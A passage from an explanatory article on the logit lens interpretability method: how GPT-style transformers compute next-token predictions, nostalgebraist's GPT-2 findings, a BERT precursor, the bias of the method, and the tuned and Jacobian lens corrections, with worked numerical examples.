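# The logit lens in GPT-style language models: what the middle layers predict, and how answers form and change

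## How a GPT-style model computes its next-token prediction

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for what comes next. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the name of a series of models from OpenAI. The design is called a decoder-only transformer, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the predominant framework for current leading models. To produce text, a program runs the model, picks one candidate, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that the program typically either draws a candidate at random according to the probabilities or picks the most probable one.

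A GPT-style model turns input text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48. Training scores only the final output, so what the intermediate layers contain is an open empirical question. Every layer passes on vectors of the same size, and the model already includes a matrix that turns such vectors into scores for words. Researchers can apply that matrix to the vectors from any earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, and read that layer in the model's own vocabulary. The final answer may already be readable halfway through the stack, or something else may appear there instead. Sometimes a correct answer appears in the middle layers and is gone by the end.

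### From text to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built it with byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Common words end up with their own entries, while rare words are split into pieces. The procedure wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces. This exception allows a word and the space before it to form a single token, such as " France".

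The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one row for every vocabulary entry. The row is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. GPT-2 adds to this row a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Most newer models put the position into the attention calculation instead, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The result is the first hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer, so a prompt of five tokens has five hidden states at every depth.

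### The residual stream

Each layer contains two sub-layers, an attention sub-layer and a feed-forward sub-layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Neither one replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

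$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + f_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the attention output and $f_l$ is the feed-forward output. Applying the equation repeatedly back to the first layer shows that $h_l$ is the original embedding plus the outputs of every sub-layer up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The sub-layers do all the processing and pass results to one another only through this sum.

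An attention sub-layer moves information between positions using several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the hidden state at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position it can read. It scales the dot products of the query with the keys and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the current position's stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and the value and output matrices control what information is moved.

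The model needs this step for the prompt about France because the last position starts out as the embedding of " is", which contains no information about any country. Only attention can bring information from " France" to that position. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where a high attention score between "river" and "bank" helps the model identify the right sense of "bank". Word order matters because a mask stops each head from reading later positions. In "the bank of the river", the hidden states at "bank" get no information from "river".

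The feed-forward sub-layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix to produce a wider vector (typically four times as wide), applies a non-linear function to each number in that vector, and projects the result back to the original width. The numbers in the wide vector are called neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how neurons can be pictured as pattern detectors, each with a fixed output vector. The better the hidden state matches a neuron's pattern, the more of that neuron's output vector the sub-layer adds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention heads primarily move information between positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

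Models differ in how they build and arrange the attention and MLP sub-layers. In GPT-2, the MLP receives the hidden state with the attention output already added. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open research models in which both sub-layers run in parallel on the same input. Other models use gated MLPs, or many MLPs of which only a few run for any given token. The equation above still holds for all of these variants because each adds its output to the stream.

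A layer can erase information from the residual stream by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the updates as accumulating monotonically, which is true of the number of terms in the sum but not necessarily of the information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure, including neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They also point out that the stream must be crowded, since at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In large models, they found that the embedding and output matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of those dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to each other.

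### From the final vector to probabilities

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, turns it into one score per vocabulary token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN, or layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Without the learned part, the vectors (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so normalisation discards a vector's overall size and keeps its pattern. GPT-2 normalises at the input of every sub-layer and once more at the end. Llama 2 and some other models use a variant called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

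The unembedding matrix $W_U$ holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or score, is the dot product of its vector with the normalised hidden state. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first probability to about 0.87 without changing the order. If the model did not normalise the hidden state, scaling it up would therefore make the prediction more confident.

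Everything between the final normalisation and the softmax is linear, so a logit splits into a sum with one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP, as Ferrando and colleagues show. Researchers can then ask how much a single head contributed to the score of " Paris". (Strictly, the split works only if the standard deviation in the normalisation stays fixed, because that number depends on the whole sum. Barez and colleagues treat it as a common rescaling for any given input.)

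GPT-2 is a tied model, meaning that its unembedding matrix $W_U$ is the transpose of its embedding matrix. Pythia is untied and has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. This difference affects what $W_U$ decodes from vectors in the early layers. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input and output vectors in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. So in an untied model, applying $W_U$ directly to the embedding of " France" may not give " France" back.

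### Why the position of one token must predict the next

During training, the target at each position is the next token in the text. At "The" the target is " capital", at " capital" it is " of", and so on. The mask prevents each position from reading its own target. A single pass over a text therefore yields a prediction at every position, though a program that generates text uses only the last one.

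A hidden state therefore has to change from representing the current token to predicting the next one. At the position of " France", it starts as a vector for " France" and must predict " is" by the final layer. But it must not lose the information about France too early, because attention still has to copy that information to the last position.

Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". They conclude that $W_U$, despite its name, should not be the inverse of $W_E$. If the model were tied, "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", ignoring position and normalisation, because both scores would be the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. Word order is not symmetric, so in GPT-2,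 which is tied, the layers have to make the two scores differ.

### Measures for comparing predictions

This example uses a four-token vocabulary and invented numbers to compare the model's final distribution for "The capital of France is" with one from an earlier layer.

| Token | Final distribution | Earlier distribution |
|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| " the" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| " a" | 1/8 | 1/4 |
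| " located" | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The **top-1 token** is the most probable one: " Paris" at the end, " the" earlier.

A token's **rank** is its position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable. " Paris" has rank 1 in the final distribution. In the earlier one, it is tied with " located" and has rank 3 if the tie is broken in its favor. Ranks in GPT-2 run from 1 to 50,257, so a token at rank 3 is very near the top even if its probability is small.

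**Entropy**, $H(p) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. The final distribution has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and complete certainty would give 0. The earlier distribution also has an entropy of 1.75 bits because it contains the same four probabilities in a different order, so two distributions can have the same entropy but give different predictions.

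**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the final distribution $p$ with the earlier distribution $q$ token by token: $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.625 bits and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.5 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

### Demonstrations, ablation and activation patching

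Demonstrations are worked examples that a user places in the prompt before the question. For example, a prompt might contain a few film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review without a label. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they can affect its predictions only through the hidden states they produce. Researchers can deliberately mislabel the demonstrations to see at which layer the predictions start to get worse.

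Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information in a hidden state, because reading the state can't show this. In an ablation, they remove one component's contribution, for example by setting a head's output to zero, and measure how the prediction changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed only parts of a hidden state in the smallest Pythia model. Given prompts like "the men in the park", they removed the parts of the noun's hidden state that marked it as plural, and the model continued with singular verbs instead of plural ones.

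Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the hidden state at " Italy" after some layer, and inserts it at the same layer in place of the state at " France" in a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from " Paris" to " Rome", the output depended on the information at that position and layer. If the answer doesn't change, the last position may already have received the information about the country at an earlier layer.

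## The logit lens: definition, calculation and first results on GPT-2

The logit lens takes the model's last two steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and applies them to a hidden state from an earlier layer. For the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{final}}(h_l)$$

and the softmax turns them into probabilities as usual. At the last layer this is simply the formula for the model's real output, so the lens gives something new only for the layers before it.

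A researcher runs the model once on a text and saves the hidden state after every layer at every position, then applies the normalisation, the matrix and the softmax to each saved vector. This gives one distribution for each combination of layer and position. A passage of 20 tokens in the largest GPT-2 gives 960 distributions with 50,257 probabilities each, or about 48 million numbers, so researchers usually reduce each distribution to a top-1 token, a rank or a KL divergence.

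An intermediate prediction is one distribution in this grid. The term doesn't imply that the model holds or uses such a prediction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the intermediate predictions at one position, ordered from the first layer to the last, a prediction trajectory.

The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property in the hidden states. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that probing every layer means training a separate probe for each one on predefined labels, such as parts of speech, and that the results may not reflect how the model does its own task. The logit lens needs no labels or training, and it expresses each layer's hidden states as predictions of the next token, which is the task the model learned.

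### The same calculation as stopping early

The final hidden state is the hidden state after layer $l$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a_k + f_k)$$

Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens by setting the sum on the right to zero, which turns $h_L$ into $h_l$ and the formula for the model's output into the formula for the lens. A reading at layer 12 of a 48-layer model is therefore exactly the output the model would give with layers 13 to 48 deleted. It includes the information that attention brought in from other positions during the first 12 layers, but none that attention would bring in later.

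Engineers call this calculation early exit when they use it to save computation, taking the model's output from an intermediate layer and skipping the later ones. People using the logit lens usually run the whole model because they want to compare its layers. Some early-exit systems also train the intermediate layers to produce usable outputs, but the logit lens involves no such training. GPT-2 wasn't trained to make layer 12's hidden state decodable by the output matrix, so only testing can show whether the result makes sense.

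### A worked example

Suppose a model has two layers, hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. This example leaves out the normalisation for now. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for " Paris", (0, 2) for " Rome" and (1, 1) for " the". At the last position of "The capital of France is", the hidden state starts at (0.5, 0.5). Layer 1 changes it to (0.5, 1.5) and layer 2 changes it to (2, 1). Each logit is the dot product of a token's unembedding vector and the hidden state, so " Rome" after layer 1 gets 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.

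| Point in the model | Hidden state | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Probabilities (Paris, Rome, the) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1, 3, 2 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 1) | 4, 2, 3 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |

The trajectory goes from no preference to " Rome" and then to " Paris". An early exit after layer 1 would give the wrong answer with a probability of about two thirds.

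The last column doesn't show how layer 2 produced the change, but we can find out by multiplying the layer's update by the unembedding vectors, as if the update were itself a hidden state. The update is (2, 1) − (0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −0.5), and the dot products are +3 for " Paris", −1 for " Rome" and +1 for " the". Adding these to the logits after layer 1 gives 4, 2 and 3, as in the table.

Researchers call this direct logit attribution, and they can apply it to anything that writes to the residual stream. If layer 2's update were the sum of (1, 0) from attention and (0.5, −0.5) from the MLP, attention would add 2 to the logit for " Paris" and 1 to the logit for " the", while the MLP would add 1 to " Paris" and subtract 1 from " Rome". Researchers can also split attention's contribution by head and the MLP's by neuron.

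The logit of " the" rose by 1, but its probability stayed at 0.245 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. " Paris" and " Rome" changed places, so " the" still has one rival 1 point above it and another 1 point below. The difference between two candidates' logits is often clearer, and here it moved by 4 in favour of " Paris" over " Rome". Direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects. Layer 1 directly added 2 to " Rome" and nothing to " Paris", but layer 2 may have made its own update only because of something in layer 1's output, and the method would not attribute any of that update to layer 1. Finding such indirect effects takes an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching.

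### What normalisation does to the split

A real model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size before unembedding it, and that size depends on all the components together. The toy model can illustrate the effect with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries. Layer normalisation is too crude here because it would turn almost any vector of two numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The RMSNorm divisor is 1.12 after layer 1 and 1.58 after layer 2.

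With these divisors, the lens gives " Rome" a logit of 2.68 after layer 1 and 1.26 after layer 2, a fall of 1.42. But dividing layer 2's contribution of −1 by the final size gives only −0.63. The rest of the fall occurs because layer 2 made the whole vector longer, so the division shrank everything already in the stream, including what layer 1 had written in favour of " Rome". For " Paris", the same calculation gives a rise of 1.90, which is more than the actual rise of 1.64.

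Direct logit attribution usually fixes the divisor at its final value, so the contributions still add up to the final logits. However, a component's contribution only approximates how much the logit would change if that component were removed, because removing it would also change the divisor for all the others. The approximation is good when the component is small compared with the whole stream, as a single head in a large model often is, and worse when the component changes the size of the vector a lot.

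### The first results on GPT-2

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the internet forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Most earlier work on the inside of transformers had looked at which tokens the attention heads attend to. nostalgebraist instead looked at what the hidden states decode to after each layer of the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,558 million parameters. Unlike the formula above, the plots in the post use hidden states after layer normalisation but before its learned scale and shift are applied.

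The main example is a passage from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, so GPT-2 could not have seen it in training. A plot shows the top-1 token at every other layer for two consecutive stretches of ten tokens. The top-1 tokens generally go from nonsense in some of the very early layers to shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and then to better guesses. Some positions skip one of these phases.

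The early layers' guesses are often wrong in an understandable way. After "GPT-3, an", they include "enormous" and "massive", where the abstract has "autoregressive". After the fragment "aut", the early guess is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers arrive at the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess starts as "million" and ends as a comma, though the abstract has "billion". Convergence in these plots means agreement with the model's final output, which can differ from the actual text, as it does in this last example.

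The top-1 token doesn't show how the other tokens rank. A second set of plots therefore shows the rank, at each earlier layer, of the token that the model finally ranks first. In most cases, this token is near the top by the middle of the network, even where another token still ranks first. The later layers then mostly reorder a short list of candidates. KL divergence from the final distribution, which takes all 50,257 tokens into account, also falls fairly smoothly over the layers.

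These results come from a handful of passages and were not averaged over a large body of text. Belrose and colleagues later evaluated the lens on many models and agree that it works reasonably well on GPT-2. They summarise the original finding as the predictions converging roughly monotonically to the final answer.

The results are different for repeated text. One prompt in the post contains "when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then starts another sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts " plasma" as the next word, but " plasma" ranks poorly until the last few layers, even though a simple rule of continuing any repeated phrase would have found it at once. In another example, where the text keeps repeating itself, only the upper half of the network predicts the repeated token, even after several repetitions.

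### Does the model discard its input?

The late appearance of " plasma" was puzzling because the post also reported that input tokens disappear from the lens's output after a single layer. Before that layer, the lens should decode each position as its own input token, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The early layers instead decode to nonsense or to simple guesses about the next token, and almost never to the current one. Measured by KL divergence, the distribution after layer 1 is already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input.

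nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers resembling the output. The sudden jump suggested that GPT-2 immediately converts its inputs into predictions and then works only on those, refining each guess in the light of the guesses at other positions. But if the model throws each input token away, it is hard to see how it can copy a rare word like "plasma" later on.

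Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, objected in the comments that the plots were misleading. Unlike a true distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a small divergence between the first layer and the output is weak evidence of how far the first layer is from the input. They suggested measuring the divergence from the input as well.

An invented example shows how much the direction of the divergence can matter. Suppose the input distribution gives " France" a probability of almost 1 and " is" a probability of $2^{-60}$, while the final distribution gives " is" one half and " France" $2^{-12}$, or about 1 in 4,000. If the log ratios are weighted by the final distribution, " is" alone contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2^{59})$, or 29.5 bits. If they are weighted by the input distribution, the divergence is only about 12 bits, nearly all of it from " France".

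A similar calculation gives reason to doubt the jump itself. A distribution that gives all 50,257 tokens the same probability has a KL divergence of at most $\log_2 50{,}257$, about 15.6 bits, from any final distribution. In the post, the divergences between the final output and the input went far above 30. So a first layer that produced this uniform distribution would also appear to jump most of the way towards the output, merely because it no longer gave almost all the probability to the wrong token.

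Following the readers' suggestion, an addendum to the post measures the divergence from the input distribution. There is still a fast jump after the input, but it's far smaller. The ranks also suggest that the model doesn't fully discard the input token. In many cases the token ranks in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, whereas a fully discarded token might be expected to rank in the tens of thousands. The first "plasma" in the copying example remains very well preserved.

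nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve a token when it is rare or surprising, so that later positions can copy it. The evidence for this is mixed. "G" and "PT", the two pieces of "GPT" in the abstract, are also unusual and the model preserves them poorly. Three commas in the same passage have very different rank trajectories, so the identity of the token can't be the only factor.

The late appearance of " plasma" is also less strange given the position the lens is applied to. Information about the first "plasma" is in the hidden state at that earlier position, so the lens on the last position can show " plasma" only after an attention head has copied something from there. In this prompt, that seems to happen late. This doesn't explain how the earlier hidden state keeps the word's identity through many layers while also turning into a prediction of what follows it.

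The hidden state may hold the input token in a form that the unembedding matrix barely picks up. A commenter proposed training a linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer, partly to test whether the information sits in directions that matter little for the output. nostalgebraist doubted that such directions existed, because a model with only 1,600 dimensions for 50,257 tokens should need all of them. Elhage and colleagues later found that the embedding and output matrices of large models mostly interact with a small fraction of the dimensions, which makes the commenter's idea more plausible. Either way, a low rank for the input token in the lens doesn't mean that the hidden state has lost the token's identity. nostalgebraist also warns in the post that the hidden states probably contain information that no distribution over tokens would reveal, and uses the word "lens" for that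 reason.

### An earlier version of the method, on BERT

Kao, Wu and colleagues applied an almost identical method to BERT in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020), probably before anyone used it on GPT-2. BERT is a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and learns to fill in masked words. The researchers fed the hidden states of every layer into BERT's pre-trained output layer, which had only received the last layer's states before, and looked at which tokens came out. BERT's output layer is slightly more complex than GPT-2's single matrix because it has a hidden layer of its own, but they too trained nothing new.

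On sentences from film reviews, most models in the BERT family reproduced more than 80% of the input tokens at the intermediate layers. For "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 of the 12-layer BERT reproduced the sentence exactly, and the outputs from the other layers had small errors such as "it was was a bittersweet".

BERT differs from GPT-2 here because the two models are trained on different tasks. BERT is trained to predict the word that belongs at each position, so a hidden state that still represents its own token is already close to what the output layer should produce. GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token. The same calculation therefore returns the sentence itself in BERT, but in GPT-2 it returns a series of guesses about what comes next, so only the GPT-2 results can show how a prediction forms.

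A reader of the 2020 post commented that the BERT paper was a few months older and used essentially the same technique. The paper's first version appeared in January 2020 under another title, *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers* (Kao, 2020). Its abstract mentions removing and duplicating layers but not decoding them with the output layer. The decoding result may have been added in a revision, so the order is a little less certain than the comment suggests.

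### Why the output matrix works on earlier layers

It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the hidden state arbitrarily. No information would be lost and the final predictions would be the same, but the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish from every layer except the last.

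The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. One is the residual connections, which add each layer's output to the existing hidden state. A layer that adds nothing leaves that state unchanged, so directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer unless training favours changing it. The other is weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training and works almost like a penalty on the sum of their squares. Under such a penalty, a single weight of 2 adds 4, while two weights of 1 in different layers add only 2 in total. Weight decay should therefore favour many small changes over one large one. This second argument is plausible, but the post doesn't test it, for instance by comparing models trained with and without weight decay.

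Earlier work on image classifiers argued that residual connections encourage every layer to move the hidden state in a direction that lowers the model's error. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model, rather than in GPT-2. They compared each layer's update with the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.05 in magnitude, where 1 is perfect alignment. Still, nearly all of the similarities were below −0.0006, compared with only about 5% for random vectors of the same dimension. Each layer therefore seems to improve the prediction a little, but the alignment is weak enough that updates could also serve other purposes, such as preparing information for later layers.

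They also removed each of the 32 layers in turn, passing its input on unchanged. Removing any layer except the first made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text, as one would expect if neighbouring layers use similar representations. Removing the first layer made the predictions much worse. This is consistent with the abrupt change that the 2020 post reported after the first layer of GPT-2, but the match is only suggestive because Pythia is a different model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

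Residual connections can't be the whole explanation, though. Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that residual connections and layer normalisation alone could account for their result, because BERT-large has both and its layers, especially the early ones, decode much less accurately than those of the smaller BERT-base. Among GPT-style models, GPT-Neo also has residual connections, yet the logit lens largely fails on it.

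## Whether a decoded token is what the model predicts at that layer

Suppose the logit lens returns " Rome" at layer 12. By definition, a copy of the model with all later layers deleted would output " Rome". Researchers often go further and write that the model predicts " Rome" at layer 12. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the reading at any depth as a valid estimate of the log-odds between two answers on the grounds that the residual stream is a sum, but a partial sum need not be an estimate of the total.

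To get from "the lens returns this token" to "the model predicts this token", one needs four premises:

1. The layer stores its content in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix reads.
2. The reading doesn't systematically favour some tokens over others.
3. The vocabulary has a token for what the layer holds.
4. The later layers use the content that the lens picks up.

### Shared coordinates

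In the toy model of the previous section, the hidden state after layer 1 is (0.5, 1.5), and the lens gives " Rome" a probability of 0.665. A second model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its hidden state after layer 1 is (1.5, 0.5). The logits for " Paris", " Rome" and " the" become 3, 1 and 2, and the lens gives " Paris" a probability of 0.665. The second model's layer 2 has weights that read the numbers in swapped order, and it adds (0.5, 0.5) where the original layer 2 added (1.5, −0.5). Both models end at (2, 1) and give the same output.

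The two models always produce the same outputs, but the lens gives opposite answers for them at layer 1. nostalgebraist's imagined GPT-2 with rotated layers is the same idea in 1,600 dimensions. Residual connections and weight decay make such a rearrangement less likely, but they don't rule it out.

Some real models come close to this, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. After the plain lens failed on GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried keeping the model's last layer in the calculation and skipping only the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues ran this extended version on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which has 32 layers, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

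On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top-1 token is often the input token in more than half the layers. At the position of " France", for example, the lens returns " France", which is implausible as a prediction because it would mean the model expects the word twice in a row. In these layers, the readings look orderly but seem to reflect the input token rather than the model's prediction of the next one.

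Belrose and colleagues also measured how much the coordinates change between layers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction and which entries vary together. Layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such large variance that they dominate the matrices. With those two removed, the matrices differ gradually more as the layers get farther apart. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding matrix was trained to decode only that layer.

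### Systematic bias

Belrose and colleagues call a readout unbiased if each token's average probability over a large body of text is the same under the lens as at the final layer. Individual readings may be wrong as long as the errors cancel out. To measure the bias, they average each layer's distributions over the whole dataset and compute the KL divergence of the result from the averaged final distribution.

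For the logit lens on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically gives the tokens the model goes on to predict between 1/32 and 1/16 of their average probability in the final output. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

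"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" argues against interpreting a logit lens prediction trajectory as a belief that changes in response to evidence. A good forecaster's probability of rain may rise or fall as new data arrive, but the average direction of the change shouldn't be predictable. With the logit lens it is predictable, because tokens that usually get too little probability at layer 10 will on average gain probability by the final layer, so someone could make money by betting against the layer 10 predictions.

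This argument counts against treating a lens probability as the model's actual prediction at that layer, but some comparisons are still informative. If the lens adds roughly the same amount to the logit of " the" on every prompt, subtracting one prompt's logit from another's removes most of that bias. A change in a token's probability from one layer to the next is harder to interpret, because the bias can differ between layers.

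### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to deal with both drifting coordinates and bias. The logit lens sets everything that the later layers add to zero. If those layers add something far from zero on average, the model may have come to rely on that average, and leaving it out distorts every reading. So the first correction is a constant vector $b_l$ that stands in for the missing updates. The second is a matrix $A_l$ that converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the final layer:

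$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Each layer gets its own affine map, which multiplies by a matrix $A_l$ and adds a constant $b_l$. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ as zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. The language model stays frozen while training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution. Training uses no human labels. The researchers trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 66 million in total, and a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

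They tested the tuned lens on text held back from training, mainly by measuring perplexity, which is low when a distribution gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much lower bias than the logit lens across the models they tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo, it gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens had given none.

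A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers too, with only a modest loss. The loss grows as the layers' covariance matrices become less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself. Both results suggest the maps capture something stable about the structure of a model's hidden states.

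### Whether the trained map supplies the answer

A lens trained to match the model's output may learn to compute the answer from information in the hidden state, and so produce it at a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

We can see this in the original toy model, without the swap, by adding the prompt "The capital of Italy is", with mirrored hidden states of (1.5, 0.5) after layer 1 and (1, 2) after layer 2. The logit lens now gives the wrong capital for both countries after layer 1 and the right one after layer 2. A tuned lens trained on these two prompts can match the final output perfectly by swapping the two entries and adding (0.5, 0.5), so it gives the right capital after layer 1. We can't tell from this fit whether layer 1 held the right capital in other coordinates or held the wrong one and layer 2 corrected it, because the fit is equally good either way.

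Belrose and colleagues reply that the lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training doesn't encourage it to learn information that the model lacks. This is a fair answer to the worry that a lens might learn facts from labels. It doesn't establish when the model computes that information, since the final layer may contain information that the model hasn't yet computed at layer 5.

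Their causal test addresses the objection more directly. They searched the hidden state for the directions that the tuned lens relies on most. They removed each direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset, and measured how much the lens's output changed. Then they removed the same direction inside the model, ran the remaining layers as usual and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. If the lens relied on information that the model doesn't use, one would expect some directions to matter a lot to the lens and little to the model, but they found no such direction.

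A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the test replaced the values along the ten most important directions at one token with values from a different text, then compared the resulting shift in the lens's distribution with the shift in the model's. The shifts were better aligned in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat better aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

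So the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model, but a direction can matter because later layers compute the answer from it, and the lens may have learned to do that computation early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one question about a colour, the model has to identify Mars and then give its colour, " red". The tuned lens gives " red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while other lenses still show the intermediate steps.

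In the first third of that model, the matrix part of the tuned lens is close to the identity, and without the constant it adds, the tuned lens gives almost the same readings as the logit lens. The constant is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens therefore scores better at these depths by shifting every reading towards typical outputs, and this shift contains no information about the particular prompt.

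Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), however, found a case in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* where the tuned lens did not decode the answer options too early. They used the lens to find the layer at which the options of a multiple-choice question fill the top ranks. Patching in hidden states from a different task, which uses no lens, changed the kind of answer the model gave at about the same depth.

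Training can also make a readout worse. *LatentLens* (2026) studies language models that receive images as vectors, called visual tokens, from a separate image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and encoder and lowered it for the other three. For one pairing, it helped in early layers, but the share then fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A plausible reason is that the model's final output at a visual token isn't a meaningful prediction, so matching it is a poor training goal.

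### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction. Instead of training a map to imitate the output, they measure how changes to a hidden state affect the final one. Make entry $j$ of the hidden state after layer $l$ slightly larger, let the later layers run, and record how much entry $i$ of the final hidden state changes. The ratios for all pairs of entries form a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers obtain it by backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, and average it:

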